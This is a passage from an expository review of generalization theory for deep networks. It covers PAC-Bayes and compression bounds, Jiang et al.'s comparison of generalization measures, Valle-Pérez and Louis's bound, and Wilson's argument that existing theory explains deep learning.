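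In four domains, Zhu and colleagues' guarantees were within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 per cent above the base models' accuracy. The compressed models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. The base model serves as the prior, so the guarantee holds only if the training prompts did not influence it, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

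### Do the measures predict which network does better?

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2020) tested this by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different widths, depths and training settings. It compared over 40 measures by how well they predicted which networks had the smaller gap between training and test error. Measures of flatness, including those from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best on average. Many measures based on norms did poorly, and some ranked the networks backwards.

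A measure that does well on average can still fail in particular cases. In a follow-up study, also from 2020, Dziugaite, Roy and others looked for the conditions under which each measure did worst. They found, according to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020), that a measure can rank networks correctly for some changes to the network and some random starting points but fail badly for others. So a measure that works when the width varies may be misleading when the amount of data varies.

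Michael Gastpar and colleagues argue that no measure can be tight in every case when a network is rich enough to fit any labels. For example, suppose that a class shatters 100m points, that the source draws them with equal probability, and that a learner returns a rule h that fits all m examples. In one case, the labels follow h everywhere, and the learner returns h whatever the sample. In another, the labels were set in advance by coin tosses, and the learner returned h only because it happened to fit the sample. The true error is 0 in the first case and about one half in the second. A measure computed from the sample and the rule has the same value in both, so a valid bound must be about one half in both, which is far from tight in the first. Letting the measure also depend on the learning algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm does well on certain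 sources, no bound can be tight for it on all sources.

Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore judge a bound by several criteria, such as whether it changes in the right way with the data set, the number of examples and the architecture. In their own bound, the prior P is the distribution of rules that a network computes when its weights are random. Let U be the set of rules that fit all the training examples, and let Q be P conditioned on U. Then train(Q) is zero and KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(U)), where P(U) is the chance that a random network fits the training data.

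P(U) depends on the labels. Every random network produces one of the 2^m possible labellings, so P(U) averages 2^(−m) over all of them. For a typical random labelling, the sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives a bound of about one half or more, as it should. Real data with simple patterns can have a P(U) far above 2^(−m), which lowers the bound.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image data sets. It was non-vacuous and followed the test error well as they changed the data, the sample size or the architecture. It does not capture the effects of a network's width or of the training method.

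### Has existing theory already explained deep learning?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that bounds with a prior already explain much of the supposed mystery of why deep networks generalize. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain why networks that can fit random labels generalize. But PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for weighted rules, which have existed for decades, allow a class of any size, provided the learner prefers some rules to others.

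Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the data lie near a simple curve, the fit uses mainly the low powers and predicts well. If the data are pure noise, the same polynomial fits them exactly. A deep network can also memorize its training data, but it can usually fit them without doing so.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that a good measure of generalization must differ between real and random labels, and file size does. Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR10 images contain about 166,000 bits, so almost any network that reproduces them needs a file at least that long, which puts the compression bound above 1. Networks trained on real labels can fit into much smaller files.

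Wilson also rejects the idea that the training method is the main reason deep networks generalize. In experiments he cites, researchers drew random weights until a network happened to fit the data, and the networks found this way generalized about as well as those trained in the usual way. His explanation is that good solutions take up far more of the weight space than bad ones, and that this advantage grows with the number of parameters.

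Much of this is convincing, and it narrows the dispute with Zhang and colleagues to which theories count as conventional. A small file guarantees a low error, but this doesn't explain why training on real images leads to a small file. Finzi and colleagues, who include Wilson, concede that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson says it is an open question why larger models tend toward compressible solutions, and suggests that real data tend to have short descriptions. That may be true, but it is the kind of assumption about the world that, according to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the word "simplicity" tends to hide.

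A bound of 16 per cent for a network with an error of 3 per cent would be equally valid if the error were 10 per cent, so it can't explain the difference between a good network and a mediocre one. Wilson writes that recent bounds become tighter as models grow. The results for Pythia agree with this, but the bounds for the rounded GPT-2 and LLaMA2 models in the table become looser with size.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, found settings in which every uniform convergence bound is vacuous. He then estimated the test error of trained networks from unlabelled data instead of using a capacity measure, and reports that the estimates were remarkably precise. For the river project, which can photograph many more fish than it can label, such an estimate may be more useful than a bound. But it applies only to a network that has already been trained, so it can't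 show in advance how much data a richer class would need.
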